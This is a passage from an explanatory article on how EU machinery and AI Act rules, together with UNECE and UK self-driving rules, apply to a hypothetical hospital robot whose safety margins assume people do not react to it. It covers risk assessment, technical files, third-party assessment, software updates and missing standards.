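The European Union also changed which law contains the requirements for machinery. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are amendments the Commission makes itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Articles 10 and 13 and the article that refers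 to Annex IV.

This saves makers work because, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, a machinery maker won't in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But until the Commission adopts the delegated acts, nobody can know whether the phrase "rationale and assumptions made" will be kept. The Machinery Regulation will also apply for more than 18 months before the deadline for the additions.

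The AI Act still applies more fully to robots under other Section A laws, such as surgical robots that count as medical devices. But if a company sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Omnibus doesn't add a similar exemption to the Machinery Regulation, so the delegated acts will probably have to settle what happens to older hospital robots.

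### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation requires every maker to carry out a risk assessment. The maker determines the limits of the machine, identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and then removes the hazards or reduces the risks. The maker must first design hazards out as far as possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. The regulation therefore doesn't let a maker use a notice to visitors in place of wider margins.

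Makers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that departs from the instructions and may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This wording fits a porter who rides on the robot better than a visitor who stops to look at it, because the visitor isn't using the robot. But the Regulation also protects any "exposed person", meaning anyone in a zone where the machine puts them at risk. To estimate how likely the robot is to hit such a person, the maker must make assumptions about how people move.

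Makers must also adapt their protection against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from interacting with the machine, to settings where people and machines share a space without working together, such as a hospital corridor. A maker could hardly assess whether people find the robot stressful while assuming that they don't react to it.

The Regulation also requires autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate their planned actions to operators in a way operators understand. A robot that signals a left turn to a porter is meant to affect where the porter walks. If the maker calibrated the margins on people who saw no signal, complying with the communication requirement could make the no-influence assumption false.

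The technical file contains the risk assessment, test results and, where authorities need it to check compliance, the source code of safety software. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, the "capabilities and limitations of the system, data, development, testing and validation processes used". A maker could write only that the robot's range of vision is eight metres and consider this description complete, though a conscientious one would mention that the film showed no robot.

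The maker keeps the file for at least ten years and shows it to national authorities on a reasoned request. The hospital has no right to see the file, but it gets the instructions, which must cover the intended use, the remaining risks and any protective measures that users should take. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. This could stop a maker from promising safety "however people behave" in a brochure if the instructions state otherwise, but printing "95% safe" without the conditions might not count as a contradiction.

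### Whether anyone outside checks the hospital robot

Makers of most machinery check their own products, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, without any outside assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six categories that require third-party assessment. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers machines with such systems built in.

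Whether the hospital robot belongs in the second category depends first on whether its prediction software ensures a safety function. Suppose the robot also has a laser scanner that stops it whenever anything comes too close. The maker can argue that the scanner and brakes protect people, and that the predictions only make the ride smoother. This is a good argument if the robot is safe without the predictions, though the scanner's protection then depends on an assumption about how fast people move. But a maker who argues this shouldn't also cite the planner's 95% guarantee as evidence of safety.

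It also depends on what "self-evolving" means, which the Regulation doesn't define. The 2022 planner's neural network learns from recordings and then stays fixed, so in everyday language it no longer evolves. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks the term may cover learned behaviour even if the maker freezes the model after training. Intertek has an interest in this reading because it sells assessments, but a maker who ignores it risks an authority later agreeing with Intertek.

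Under the narrow reading, the robot needs no outside assessment. Unless one of the other compulsory categories applies, its software then isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't meet the second condition in Article 6(1). The requirements that the Commission must add by 2028 would not apply to it. The meaning of one unclear term could therefore determine whether an outsider checks the robot and whether anyone has to document its assumptions.

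The narrow reading would also wrongly favor robots whose guarantees assume more about people. A robot with fixed margins that depend on the no-influence assumption could go on sale after a self-assessment. A robot that adjusts its margins to how people respond would be more likely to need an outside assessor, because it looks much more like a self-evolving system.

The adaptive robot faces another obstacle because the European Union requires makers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. In the earlier example of adaptive conformal prediction, the margin shrank by 1 cm after each success, so 50 successes in a row would reduce a margin of 1 m to 50 cm. The maker could set a minimum of, say, 80 cm. This wouldn't weaken the long-run guarantee, because a wider margin can only reduce the number of misses, but it might slow the robot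 down.

### Tracing the no-influence assumption

If the robot's predictions ensure a safety function and the authorities adopt the broad reading, the assumption should appear in the risk assessment, where the maker estimates the chance of a collision with a visitor, and in the technical file, among the limitations of the data and testing. If the delegated acts keep the AI Act's wording, the maker will also have to explain why it chose the assumption.

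An outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, would examine the file before sale. Under the usual procedure, it approves a type of robot, so one approval can cover every hospital that buys the model. The assessor can ask whether the film showed a robot, but it can't know how visitors behave in each hospital's entrance hall. After the sale, an authority can request the file, but would probably do so only after a complaint or an accident.

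The maker would have to warn the hospital in the instructions that the robot may misjudge people who stop or turn in response to it, since this is a foreseeable remaining risk. The Machinery Regulation does not require the maker to give the hospital the calibration film, the miss rate or the proof step that depends on the assumption, so a hospital that wants these has to ask for them in its contract.

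The European Union requires self-evolving machines in service to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and the maker must make it possible to keep these data for a year. The records could show how often people left their prediction regions, though they would miss people the robot failed to detect. The Regulation requires the records only so that an authority can check conformity. It does not give access to the hospital and its insurer, which could use the figures every week.

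The delegated acts must also reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which require makers to collect performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents such as deaths and serious injuries. If a visitor leaves a prediction region unharmed, that isn't a serious incident, so an authority might not hear of a rising miss rate until somebody gets hurt. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Adding the miss rate to that template would be an easy improvement.

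The hospital has few duties under these rules. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and report problems to the maker, but the delegated acts don't have to reflect that article. National workplace-safety law may fill some of the gap for staff, but visitors may have less protection.

### An update that makes the robot faster

Suppose the maker sends out an overnight update that raises the robot's top speed from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. This changes how the robot drives, so it should prompt a new check of whether the assumption holds, but an update to how it calls a lift usually shouldn't.

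The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but this update probably isn't one. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and the manufacturer planned this one, though the text doesn't specify whether it must have done so before selling the robot. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires either new guards or protective devices and changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A faster robot may need only wider margins, which are set in its software.

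The maker remains responsible for the robot's conformity and must correct, withdraw or recall a robot it has reason to believe no longer conforms. If a notified body approved the type, the maker must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity. But if the maker did the assessment itself, it also decides whether its own update affects conformity.

The AI Act has a better test, under which a modification is substantial if the maker didn't plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Evidence recorded at 0.8 m/s is of little use for assessing a robot driving at 1.2 m/s, so the update would arguably qualify. But this definition isn't on the list for the delegated acts either. The list does include Article 17, on quality management, which requires makers to have procedures for managing modifications. The Commission could use this to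 close part of the gap.

The European Commission listed two concerns among its reasons for revising the old machinery rules: software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale, and doubts about whether makers can fully assess machine-learning risks before sale. The new Regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An investigator could use this log to establish which version was running when a robot hit a visitor, and then ask the maker what evidence it had for that version.

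### Standards that are still missing

These legal requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A maker who follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The wording of the standards will therefore matter more to many engineers than that of the law.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write technical specifications for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act. The work is late, and the European Union gave delayed standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements in the Omnibus. Once the AI Act standards exist, makers of high-risk machinery can rely on them until machinery has AI standards of its own. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety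 laws together.

A data standard could have the same gap as a datasheet. A maker who followed it would then get the presumption of conformity without considering the no-influence assumption. One more clause could prevent this by requiring makers to record whether the machine was present when they collected the data, how it was driving, and how that differs from the version on sale.

### The United Nations rules for driverless cars

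Rules for driverless cars rely more on the maker's argument that the vehicle is safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation is provisionally numbered 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a hospital corridor.

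According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's leaders explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the company's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Makers also need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system (UN News, 2026). Such an audit, like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, examines procedures and need not test any particular assumption.

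Because the rules set so few fixed limits, makers will largely have to choose and defend their own assumptions about other road users. The no-influence assumption is most likely to come up in the rules on testing, which require makers' test environments, including simulators, to meet credibility criteria. An authority could accept replayed recordings of pedestrians as evidence that a car detects people, but reasonably reject them as evidence of how people respond to its driving.

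GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of UN rules for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system. These rules require virtual, track and real-world tests as well as a safety case. Only the real-world tests are sure to include people whom nobody has programmed or instructed.

Both sets of rules continue to apply after approval. A draft guidance document, described by GlobalAutoRegs, explains the safety case, which events in service makers must report, and how authorities assess compliance, but it adds no obligations. If the list of reportable events covers only crashes, it will omit the unexpected but harmless events that an auditor needs to test assumptions.

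Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver knows that a pedestrian may freeze when a car approaches quickly, so a company whose software assumed otherwise would have trouble meeting that standard. The Act also makes it a criminal offence for a company to withhold safety information from the government or give it false safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. This gives companies a strong reason to disclose doubts they already have, but it does much less about assumptions that nobody at the company has thought to question, because the company may have no evidence to withhold.
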